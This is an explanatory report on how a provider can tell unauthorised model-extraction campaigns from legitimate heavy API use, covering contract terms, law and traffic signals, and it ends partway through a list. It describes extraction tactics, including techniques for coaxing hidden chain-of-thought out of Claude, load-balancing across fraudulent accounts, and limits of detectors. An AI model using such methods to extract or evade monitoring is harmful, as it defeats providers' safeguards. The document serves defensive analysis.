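# Telling model extraction apart from legitimate high-volume API use

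## What extraction is and why ordinary heavy use resembles it

Model extraction is collecting an AI model's answers, without its owner's permission, in order to copy the model's abilities into another model. The people who do it open accounts, send a great many questions and keep the replies, so they don't need to break into anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini, both described such operations in 2026 and treat them as a breach of their terms. Both companies also seek customers who send millions of questions, and Anthropic charges half price for questions sent in bulk. So somebody at the company has to look at a very busy account and decide whether its owner is copying the model or using it legitimately.

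### Accounts, keys and distillation

Most people use a model through a chat window, but businesses usually use an API (application programming interface), an internet address where a program can send questions and receive answers automatically. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, bills by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A customer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string of characters. According to Anthropic's *Creating message batches*, every request must include a key so that the company's servers can identify the account that sent it.

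Accounts don't always match customers one to one, though. One operator can open thousands of accounts under false names, and a thief with a stolen key can send requests through someone else's account.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It takes three steps:

1. Send prompts to a strong model, the "teacher".
2. Store each prompt together with the teacher's answer.
3. Train a second model, the "student", until it gives similar answers to similar prompts.

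The third step varies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes some operators who trained directly on Claude's answers and others who had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could guide another model's training.

None of this is improper in itself. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Even the US government's September 2026 advisory against Chinese distillation campaigns accepts distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique (summarised in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*).

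Distillation becomes extraction when it is done without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that Google Cloud sells distillation as a service but that distilling Gemini without permission violates Google's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation more narrowly, as a covert campaign on an industrial scale. The two definitions differ on small cases. A lone researcher who trains a student model on a few thousand Gemini answers without permission meets Google's definition but not Anthropic's. Google reports extraction attempts by researchers as well as companies. This report uses "extraction campaign" to mean the organised kind, usually with many accounts under one operator.

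### Four kinds of legitimate heavy user

A batch job is a large set of requests that a program submits at once, with no person waiting for each answer. Baranowski's *Simplifying Large-Scale LLM Processing across Instacart with Maple* describes how the American grocery-delivery company Instacart runs them. Its catalogue team uses language models to find errors in product listings, such as wrong package sizes. An employee supplies a table of products and a single prompt, and the in-house system applies that prompt to every row. The provider therefore receives the same template many times, each with a different product filled in. In February, Anthropic described an extraction campaign with a similar pattern, in which variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times.

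Evaluation teams send a fixed set of test questions to measure a model, or to check that a product built on it still works. *Offline LLMs, Online Personalization* (Ji, Saboo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the delivery company DoorDash, where a model writes personalised shop-page headings. The engineers score the results on a fixed sample whenever they revise their prompt, and they made more than ten revisions for each use case. Separate, smaller models do part of the scoring, each with its own rubric. A provider serving those smaller models sees rubric-based grading in bulk, which DeepSeek also sought.

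Ordinary heavy use can resemble extraction closely enough to trigger a detector. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose questions are jointly unusual, and tested it on real chat logs with simulated campaigns mixed in. When harmless groups of three or ten accounts worked through GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, the monitor fired in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar concludes that it detects a coordinated shift of topic rather than extraction.

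Academic researchers use models to label or analyse more material than people could read. Microsoft Research's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes classifying large numbers of conversations between people and AI systems, with batch processing as one option. A university group might take on the same job. Some research even includes distillation. Khilar trained small student models on his simulated campaigns to find out how much an attacker would gain from each.

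Of the ordinary heavy uses, making synthetic data, which is text or other data that a model generates for later use, comes closest to extraction. Instacart's search team trains ranking models using language models, and the company's machine-learning training workflows send their prompts through the same bulk system as the catalogue team. Suppose such a workflow prompts a model a few hundred thousand times to pick which of two products better fits a search for "oat milk", then trains a small ranker on the replies. That process includes all three steps of distillation. The student model ranks groceries and doesn't compete with any chatbot, which is a real difference, but whether that makes the training permissible depends on the wording of the contract.

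These categories describe types of work more than types of company, since one company can do several. DoorDash runs batch jobs and evaluations, Instacart runs batch jobs and training workflows, and a provider may receive each company's different types of traffic mixed together.

### Why volume does not settle it

A large extraction campaign can average few requests per account, which makes it hard to detect by counting each account's requests. Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026 attributed over 150,000 exchanges (a question and its answer) to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese lab. The traffic came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 690 requests each. Anthropic didn't say how long this took, but even within a single month the average would be only 23 requests per account per day.

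The September report has larger totals and, for some campaigns, enough detail to work out a daily rate. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between May and July. On the busiest days, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million, or about 860 per account per day. Moonshot ran a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests through its own accounts. Its customers believed they were using Kimi, but Claude was answering. In ten days the relay passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day, which is fewer than many people send in an hour.

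An earlier count for Alibaba also comes from a letter in which Anthropic told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the exchanges from April 22 to June 5, an average of about 26 per account per day.

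Legitimate use can match some extraction campaigns in volume. Anthropic's *Batch processing* allows 100,000 requests in one batch, up from 10,000 when the service opened (*Introducing the Message Batches API*, 2024), and lists large-scale evaluations, data analysis and bulk text generation among the intended uses. Most batches finish within an hour. Two batches would hold all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. OpenAI's *Batch API* allows 50,000 requests per batch and 2,000 new batches an hour. That would be 100 million requests an hour, but a separate cap on queued tokens keeps customers well below that. The one extraction campaign that Google has published came to just over 100,000 prompts. A developer on OpenAI's forum submitted nearly as many requests in two batches of 50,000, and complained in *Requests per limit rate limit exceeded in Batch API* that 18,325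 requests in one of them had failed.

Large companies send far more than this. Single jobs at Instacart have exceeded 10 million prompts. DoorDash makes one request per consumer for each use, and a refresh covers millions of consumers. For the largest customers, the published figures are in tokens. *Google leans on token metrics not revenue to showcase AI growth* (The Decoder) reports that about 150 Google customers each used around a trillion tokens in a year, and *The 112 billion quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a later count of 330 customers above one trillion, including 35 that reached ten trillion. Converting tokens to requests requires a guess about request length. A trillion tokens a year is about 274,000 requests a day at 10,000 tokens per request, or about 27,000 at 100,000 tokens per request.

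| Traffic | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi's campaign | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 | eWeek |
| Zhipu, processing of captured reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 | Anthropic |
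| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 860 | Anthropic |
| One full Claude batch a day | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | Anthropic |
| Google customer, 10,000 tokens per request (assumed) | 100 million | 1 (assumed) | 365 | 274,000 | The Decoder |
| Instacart job of 10 million prompts | 10 million | 1 (assumed) | 7 (assumed) | 1.4 million | Baranowski |

The conclusion holds even if the assumptions in the last rows are off by a lot. If the trillion-token customer spread its requests over fifty accounts, each would still send more than 5,000 a day, about six times the average at Alibaba's peak. An alarm set at 1,000 requests per account per day would catch Instacart and miss the average account in every campaign in the table. Some accounts are busier than these averages suggest. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure went through "hundreds" of accounts,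 so each averaged at least 3,400. But extractors use many accounts to keep the volume on each one low, so ranking accounts by volume tends to put legitimate heavy users above extractors.

Combining the accounts' totals is of limited help, even if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Baranowski's statistics on processing speed come from about 580 batches of 40,000 to 50,000 prompts each, or 23 to 29 million prompts in total. The top of that range matches the whole Alibaba campaign in the June letter. Extraction can also be very small. Khilar's student models gained measurable mathematical skill from 3,000 queries, three per cent of one Claude batch.

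### Three terms for a detector's mistakes

A false positive is a legitimate request, session or account that a detector flags as extraction. The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are extraction. People often confuse the two measures. The false-positive rate is an honest customer's chance of being flagged, while precision tells a reviewer how likely it is that a flagged account is really extracting. Where extraction is rare, precision can be poor even if the false-positive rate is very low.

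A rate also means little without its unit. One false flag per 100,000 legitimate requests sounds negligible, yet a customer who submits one full Claude batch a day would collect about one flag daily. Khilar counts in weeks: the best-calibrated of his early detectors raised a false alarm in 0.7% of the weeks that contained no campaign. When it fired on a real one, 94–100% of the accounts it pointed to belonged to the campaign, which is very high precision, but it had found only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. (His simulated attackers also made up at least 14% of the accounts under watch. A provider would be looking for a far smaller share, and precision would suffer.)

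### The provider sees only the questions

Extraction becomes an offence at the third step, training, which happens on somebody else's computers. The provider sees only the prompts it receives and the answers it returns. Storing those answers doesn't prove extraction, since nearly every business customer stores them.

Anthropic's February disclosure includes a sample prompt like those it saw in extraction campaigns. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, base its findings on real data, and set out its reasoning in full. A consultancy could send the same prompt in its ordinary work, and Anthropic grants that it may look benign on its own. According to the company, the campaign becomes apparent when hundreds of coordinated accounts send slight variations of the same request, all targeting one narrow ability.

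Coordination among fake accounts is useful evidence, but it mainly shows that somebody is hiding, and they may have reasons other than extraction. The September report also covers a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles. It used proxy services and many throwaway accounts, and its automated personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic was right to ban the studio for deceiving the people who talked to those profiles. Judged by volume and concealment alone, the operation would look like an extraction campaign, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the studio was training a model.

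Extraction can also happen through genuine questions. The requests in Moonshot's relay came from customers with real work to do, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Khilar concludes that any monitor with access only to the queries may be unable to detect campaigns of this type. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained partly on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, so it did not need to send the questions itself. The people in those conversations had reached Claude through third-party apps and routing services, which logged what they typed and sold it.

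## What the terms of service forbid and allow

Whether a company may train its own model on another model's answers depends on the contract it accepted when it opened its account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's agreement give business customers ownership of the answers, and Google promises not to claim ownership of them. All three contracts still forbid customers from using the answers to train certain models. The companies define those models differently, so a training run that OpenAI expressly permits can breach Anthropic's rules.

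### OpenAI: competing models only, with two exceptions

Section 3.3(e) of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids business customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It does not forbid them from training other models. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, the current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and it still bore that date when ConductAtlas last captured it in October. The clause was already in the May 2025 version. OpenAI's copy for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved on April 30, 2026, has the same wording.

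Even a model that competes may fall under one of two exceptions. A customer may train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as a program that sorts emails by topic, provided it doesn't distribute or sell them to others. It may also fine-tune (train further on new examples) the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose on its price list. Both exceptions date back at least to OpenAI's August 2023 business terms (OpenAI, 2023). The agreement has no procedure for requesting another exception, but a large customer could negotiate one in a signed order form, which overrides the standard text wherever the two conflict.

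Extraction campaigns usually break other clauses as well. OpenAI's customers may not buy or sell API keys or get around rate limits (caps on how fast an account can send requests). They also may not "reverse engineer" the service, which OpenAI defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A reviewer who finds that a customer bought or sold keys can therefore establish a violation without deciding whether anyone's model competes with ChatGPT.

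### Google: competing models, and nothing that comes from Search

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since March 23, forbid customers from using the API to "develop models that compete with the Services". They also forbid reverse engineering the service or trying to extract or copy its models and data. Google makes no exception for classifiers and doesn't name anyone who could grant one.

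The rules are much stricter for Grounding with Google Search, a feature in which Gemini bases its answers on search results. A customer may not use those answers to train any model, competing or not, and may not analyse them or "otherwise learn from" them. Google also forbids training on Maps data that Gemini returns.

These terms cover the Gemini API but not Gemini bought as a Google Cloud service, which has its own contract. Google's general terms of service are broader than either description suggests. As ConductAtlas reads them, they forbid using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop any kind of outside machine-learning model. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were equally broad and banned developing "machine learning models or related technology". A reviewer therefore has to establish which contract the customer accepted before reading any clause.

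### Anthropic: a narrow clause and a wide policy

Under Section D.4 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models and reselling Claude, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The customer also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or support anyone else's attempt to do these things. Anthropic (2024) put nearly the same sentence into its terms for Claude sold through Google's cloud, so the ban has also covered customers who buy Claude there.

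Section D.2 makes Anthropic's Usage Policy part of the contract, and the policy forbids more than D.4, which on its own would allow a customer to train any model that doesn't compete with Claude. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, by the German technology writer Cornelißen (2026), reports that the policy, as consulted on November 26, forbids using outputs to train an AI model without prior permission and expressly names "model scraping" and "model distillation". The ban applies whether or not the trained model competes with Claude.

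It is unclear how far Anthropic applies the wider rule. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic clarifies*, a news item from August 2026, describes support pages that mention only competing models. A customer could cite those pages in its defence, but the Commercial Terms have no clause that ranks D.4 above the policy. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, does rank its documents. The cautious reading is that any training on Claude's answers needs Anthropic's permission. On that reading, a reviewer who finds a customer training an email sorter on Claude's answers without permission has found a breach of the policy, but not the kind of operation that Anthropic's threat reports describe.

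Of the three, OpenAI expressly allows the most. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow even more. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive software licences, and expressly allowed people to distil it. A company that runs such a model on its own computers also has no provider watching its traffic.

### Why "competing" is hard to apply

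None of the three companies defines "compete", even though OpenAI's agreement ends with several pages of definitions that cover terms as plain as "API" and "Account".

A retailer might pay $10,000 a month for a model to answer customers' questions, save the answers, train a small model on them and cancel the subscription. The retailer doesn't sell its model, so it isn't competing with the provider in the everyday sense, but the provider has lost a sale to a model trained on its own outputs. The retailer is in breach if "competing" includes replacing the provider's product, but not if it only means offering a rival product for sale.

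OpenAI's classifier exception gives some support to the stricter meaning. It covers only models that the customer keeps private, and OpenAI would have little need to exempt those if a private model could never compete. The retailer's lawyer could answer that companies often write exceptions to reassure customers. Neither reading is absurd, but I expect most people would side with the retailer on the ordinary meaning of the word.

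The provider's product range also changes. A firm that trained a model to review contracts might have competed with none of the provider's products in 2023 and with several by 2026. OpenAI's clause forbids using output to *develop* a competing model, which suggests judging whether the model competes at the time of training, but a firm that retrains every few months would need a new judgment each time.

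Anthropic's wording is also difficult to apply because it covers competing products and services as well as models. If D.4 is read literally, a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug in a rival chat app breaches it without training anything. Yet in section A.1 of the same terms, Anthropic invites customers to build products on Claude, and many of those overlap with something Anthropic sells. An archived set of Anthropic's terms went further and treated developing or training any AI model as an example of competing. Anthropic relied on D.4 when it withdrew OpenAI's access in 2025.

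Court rulings may not settle this soon, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms require private arbitration for most disputes, and an arbitrator's decision about one customer's model needn't become public.

### Six cases

The contracts don't include worked examples, so the verdicts below are based on their wording. The verdict "Forbidden without permission" follows the cautious reading of Anthropic's Usage Policy.

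| Use of the answers | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for internal use | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden without permission |
| Small support chatbot fine-tuned on outputs | Unclear; allowed if the student is an OpenAI model | Unclear | Forbidden without permission |
| Synthetic test records | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coding assistant trained on outputs and sold to the public | Forbidden, unless the student is an OpenAI model | Forbidden | Forbidden without permission |
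| Regression test that stores answers | Allowed | Allowed, except for answers based on Search | Allowed |
| Open dataset of outputs | Unclear | Unclear; forbidden for answers based on Search | Unclear |

**A classifier for internal use.** Suppose a shop uses a model to label 200,000 customer emails as refunds, complaints or delivery questions, then trains a small classifier on them to sort new ones. OpenAI's first exception covers this. Google has no such exception, but an email sorter doesn't compete with Gemini on any ordinary reading of the terms. For Claude, the shop should ask Anthropic first. Instacart's product ranker is similar. Under OpenAI's terms, it would probably count as a model that organises data, as long as Instacart kept it in-house. If Instacart licensed it to other grocers, the exception would no longer apply, and permission would depend on whether a grocery ranker competes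 with OpenAI.

A shop's small support chatbot writes text, so OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't cover it. If the shop fine-tunes one of OpenAI's own models, the other exception applies. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model instead, whether the terms allow it depends on what "compete" means. Google's wording is slightly more favorable to the shop, because the services it gives as examples, the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, are tools for developers, and a chatbot that answers questions about late parcels is very different from either.

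**Synthetic test records.** A bank might ask a model for 50,000 invented customers, with names, addresses and account histories, so that its engineers can test software without using real people's data. All three contracts allow this unless the bank, for example its fraud team, later trains a model on the records.

**A coding assistant sold to the public** is the clearest breach, since all three companies sell models for writing code. OpenAI's terms still allow it in one case. Their fine-tuning exception doesn't restrict distribution, so a company may fine-tune an OpenAI model on OpenAI's outputs and sell access to an assistant built on it. OpenAI then earns money each time somebody uses the assistant.

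**A regression test that stores answers.** A regression test sends the same questions after every change to a product and compares the new answers with the old ones, without training a model. Cornelißen concludes that Anthropic's ban doesn't cover such tests, though he adds that they may look like distillation from outside. He was writing about an anonymous company's unverified complaint that Anthropic had accused it of distillation. Google's exception for Search lets a customer store search-based answers for up to two years to improve how its application displays them, but only answers that it has displayed. Answers from an automated test that no user sees don't qualify, so even a careful team could break the rule by accident.

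**An open dataset of outputs.** Suppose a research group publishes 50,000 questions with a model's answers. The group trains nothing, but a stranger may download the file and train a rival chatbot. Anthropic's ban on supporting such attempts by others might apply if the group advertised the file as training data for chatbots, but would be hard to apply if the group published it to document the model's errors. OpenAI has no equivalent clause about third parties, but could argue that compiling the file amounts to "model extraction". Google makes customers responsible for how the people they share content with use it. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which cover unfinished products on its cloud, also forbid showing outputs to third parties without written permission. Google exempts a list of models from this rule, including Gemini 3 Flash on its agent platform.

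### Synthetic data and the distillation services on sale

These rules are hardest for customers who generate synthetic data, because whether the use is allowed depends on what they do with the data afterwards. A customer who sends the prompt "Write 500 complaints from bank customers about card fees" could want test data, examples to train a complaint classifier, or training data for a general chatbot. OpenAI allows the first two uses and forbids the third, though the requests and answers may be identical in all three cases.

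A customer's purpose for the data can also change after generating it. A team that generated complaints in March to test a web form may give the file to a machine-learning team in September. If the September project breaches the contract, the provider's records would still show only the March requests, and perhaps no one involved will have read the terms. A customer can protect itself by recording which model produced each dataset and what the dataset may be used to train.

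A customer who wants to train a student model openly has three options. It can ask for written permission, which Anthropic's terms expressly provide for. It can use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation. Or it can use a distillation service that includes permission, offered by the company that runs the teacher.

Distillation services restrict which models can be the student. OpenAI's exception covers only models in its own fine-tuning and other listed services, so a customer can't use it to train a Llama or Qwen model. Google Cloud also sells a distillation service, and Amazon's Bedrock platform opened a preview of one in December 2024. Amazon's preview paired each teacher with smaller models from the same developer, so a large Claude model could train a smaller Claude model but not one of Amazon's.

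These services remove much of the guesswork from reviewing flagged accounts, because the training takes place on the provider's or the cloud's own systems. But they suit some customers badly. A company that fine-tunes an OpenAI model must keep paying OpenAI to run it, and can't install it on a handheld scanner in a warehouse with no internet connection. That company has a legitimate reason to want its own student model, but its traffic will look like extraction while it collects the training data.

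### Who is bound, and what a provider must prove

A contract binds only the parties to it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that when requests pass through intermediaries, layers of accounts or several countries, the provider may struggle to show that the company training the student model ever agreed to anything. For example, SenseTime bought Claude conversations from data vendors. The apps and routing services that collected the conversations may have had a contract with Anthropic, but buying them from a vendor doesn't make SenseTime a party to it.

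Monash Lens lists what a provider has to establish to get damages, even from its own customer: who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. Harm is especially hard to establish because the provider would have to show how much of a rival's ability came from the provider's answers rather than from the rival's own work.

Damages may also be modest. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. An extractor that had spent $400,000 on Claude in that period could argue that it owed $400,000 at most. OpenAI's terms protect it better, because customers who breach section 3.3 can't rely on the exclusion of lost profits, and the cap on total liability doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

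In practice, a provider can suspend a customer even if its suspicion could never support a successful claim for damages. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaching D.4, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Anthropic's customers must also answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. OpenAI's standard agreement allows suspension when a customer "violates" the agreement, and doesn't mention reasonable belief. That wording protects customers a little more, although OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether a violation has happened.

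Other areas of law don't easily fill the gap. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews them in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* and rejects the label "theft". Copyright doesn't help the provider, since an AI system can't be an author and distillation doesn't copy the model's code. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. He accepts that the position would differ if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence of that. Anthropic's September report described Zhipu processing reasoning captured from Claude. If that included reasoning Claude doesn't show to users, the trade secret argument is stronger than he thought.

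He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, more promising. Breaking terms of service generally isn't enough to violate it, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law concerns whether people may access the information, not why they want it. But a company that returns under false names after a provider has cut it off is evading an access control, which could bring civil or even criminal liability. The legal risk is therefore much greater for using false identities, which a provider can often document, than for the training, which it usually can't.

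### Do the terms restrain competition?

Critics object that a few companies are using their contracts to stop customers from becoming rivals. Sokhansanj opposes new legislation rather than the existing clauses, and he does not object to providers shutting down accounts that distil, but his reasons also apply to the clauses. AI companies trained their models on shared human knowledge and built on open-source software and published research. If they can learn from everybody while preventing others from learning from their models, he argues, both AI capabilities and economic power will become more concentrated. He also notes that distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

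Customers can't easily get better terms by switching providers, either. Cornelißen tells developers who recommend switching because of Anthropic's rules that OpenAI also forbids using its outputs for competing models.

Anthropic replies that a customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers is using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to build a direct rival, and that any software company would object to this. The customer also accepted the terms freely. The restrictions are partly mutual, since Anthropic promises not to train on its commercial customers' data and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer agrees. Monash Lens notes that US copyright law doesn't reward effort alone, however expensive. That is a good argument against claiming a property right in a model's behaviour, but it is weaker when the company is enforcing a contract.

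OpenAI and Anthropic also argue on security grounds that distillation is a way around US export controls, because it could give foreign rivals abilities that the controls are meant to keep from them. Sokhansanj takes the concern seriously but doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. He observes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. He wants the US government's AI testing centre to study the question before Congress adds restrictions.

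The investment argument is convincing when a rival lab harvests millions of answers to train a general-purpose model. It's much weaker when a shop trains an email sorter, which takes no customers from Anthropic. The Usage Policy still forbids this unless the shop asks first. OpenAI has exempted private classifiers since at least 2023, so a provider can evidently protect itself against rivals without such a broad rule.

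## Which traffic signals separate extraction from legitimate work

A provider can't watch a customer train a model, so it has to judge from the requests and account details. In February, Anthropic named three hallmarks of an extraction campaign: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) added more signs in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists the methods that extractors use in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* and acknowledges that each also has benign uses.

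Most of the nine signals below come from these documents. Six concern what an account asks for and how much, and three concern who operates the account.

### Volume

A provider can count an account's requests or tokens over an hour or a day. Extraction needs volume because each training example requires one exchange, but the largest legitimate customers send far more per account than any published campaign did. The agencies recommend three narrower measurements: how much an account uses compared with what its subscription costs, whether a new account goes straight to its maximum, and whether it sends requests at the rate of a large enterprise.

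The subscription measurement responds to a practice reported by the NSA, CISA and FBI, in which Chinese AI companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. Because a subscription has a flat price, a one-person plan that runs at its limit day and night probably serves several people or a program. But one programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight can produce the same pattern. A new account at full capacity may belong to a company that has moved a finished product over from another provider. A rate typical of a large enterprise is odd only if the account belongs to someone like a student.

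SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that thousands to millions of queries on a single topic are "far exceeding legitimate use". That can't be right even at the upper end of the range, because Instacart's largest jobs are bigger and a grocery catalogue is a single topic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) is more careful, and warns that high-volume enterprise work can produce some of the same signals.

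### Repeated prompt templates

A provider can find templates by comparing prompts after removing the parts that vary. Extraction produces templates because a program writes the prompts and answers in a uniform format are easier to train on. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before the final answer by adding one fixed prompt to every request. They then saved the transcripts and converted them into training data.

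Nearly every business that calls a model from a program also reuses prompts, so a repeated template within one account is almost worthless as evidence of extraction. The same template appearing across accounts is more useful. Khilar points out that the fixed prompt linked Alibaba's accounts to one another.

Honest accounts can share a template too. A company's scripts may send the same prompt from several accounts, and unrelated users of the same coding tool all send the instructions it adds. A provider can recognise the instructions that come with popular software and discount them. If several hundred accounts still share a template that appears nowhere else, they probably have a common operator, and the reviewer can ask whether that operator is open about running them all.

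### Valuable skills and systematic coverage

A classifier can sort an account's requests by task and measure how much of its traffic goes to a few tasks. The campaigns Anthropic described in February targeted agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out a task over many steps), tool use and coding, which the company considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. An extractor has no reason to pay for answers its own model can already give, so it makes sense to concentrate on these abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists similar targets: mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, work with images and other media, and general reasoning.

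Legitimate customers also pay for the abilities that extractors target. A company that sells a coding assistant may send almost nothing but code. The overlap grows as the list of targets gets longer. The agencies' account of what Chinese companies took includes legal work, customer-service dialogue, question answering and creative writing, which make up a large part of what businesses buy. Concentrated traffic is more informative when it doesn't match the customer's stated business. A flower shop, for example, would have little ordinary reason to send 40,000 requests about kernel development, one of Alibaba's targets.

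Coverage is systematic when requests span a whole skill, like the exercises in a textbook. Ordinary demand is more concentrated on popular questions, with few requests about obscure ones. An extractor has reason to remove near-duplicates and fill gaps, because a training set benefits from variety.

Khilar built this contrast into one of his detectors, which flags groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic without the clusters of near-identical questions that ordinary groups produce. He expected it to pick out machine-generated training questions. But in his simulations it caught campaigns made of human-written problems in 94% of weeks and campaigns made of generated maths problems in only 79%, so it can't have been responding to machine generation.

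Systematic coverage can help a reviewer distinguish a program from a crowd of people typing, but most legitimate heavy users also run programs. Evaluation runs are systematic by design, and a retailer processing its whole catalogue includes every product once, however obscure.

### Requests for step-by-step reasoning

Anthropic has built detectors for prompts that try to make Claude write out its chain of thought, the intermediate steps between a question and an answer. This text is valuable for training because a model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Providers usually hide the full chain of thought or show only a summary.

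The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of collecting a model's reasoning. An extractor may ask for the reasoning along with the answer, submit a draft chain of thought for the model to criticise, or have the model grade another model's work and explain the grade in detail. DeepSeek used a variation, asking Claude to imagine and write down the reasoning behind a completed answer.

Many legitimate customers need explanations. A tutoring service has to show its working, a bank may need to give an auditor the reasons for a decision, and an evaluation team that uses a model as a grader wants to know why an answer lost marks. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is also a standard way to get better answers.

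Attempts to recover reasoning that the provider withholds are much stronger evidence. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A tutoring service has no need to do this. Security researchers might, because they test whether protections work, but a provider can check whether it has given them permission. It has to check carefully, because Anthropic found that security research programmes were among the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

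### A fast switch to each new model

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An extractor has good reason to switch quickly, because the older model's answers are less useful for training once a better model is available. A provider can track how soon after a release each account moves its traffic.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies treat MiniMax's speed in switching to a new model as evidence that it was watching the provider and had its infrastructure ready. That's a reasonable inference, but any well-run software company could switch as quickly. Coding tools compete to offer new models on launch day, and evaluation teams test them then because people want the results right away. A program set to use "the latest version" may switch automatically.

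Enterprise batch jobs tend to switch to a new model later, because their owners have to check that its output still works. A fast switch therefore helps slightly in separating extraction from batch work, but helps little in separating it from evaluation. Frequent switching between models, another sign on the agencies' list, can be innocent, because many companies save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

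### Synchronised timing across accounts

A provider can check whether accounts start, stop and speed up together, and whether work moves to other accounts when one stops. Anthropic saw identical patterns and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts, and concluded that DeepSeek was spreading work across them (load balancing) to send more requests, keep going if an account failed and avoid detection. Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

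Shared start times are weak evidence of a common operator because many programs start at midnight or on the hour. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Work moving between accounts is stronger evidence, but honest companies also keep a spare account in case the main one reaches its limit.

Khilar simulated a test for such movement, in which the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts take over the work. In every run, the test caught simulated campaigns that reassigned their work. It also flagged an honest team with a backup arrangement 82–98% of the time, so the provider could infer from a positive result that the accounts have one operator, but not what that operator is doing.

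### Shared payment and network details

Someone who needs thousands of accounts will tend to reuse cards, servers and registration details. Anthropic found shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts, and the agencies list similar registration and payment details as a sign of extraction. Legitimate accounts share such details too. A head office may pay for every department with one card, and a university may connect thousands of people to the internet through a few network addresses.

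Links of this sort can identify an operator when several kinds agree. Anthropic attributed its February campaigns to specific labs on four grounds:

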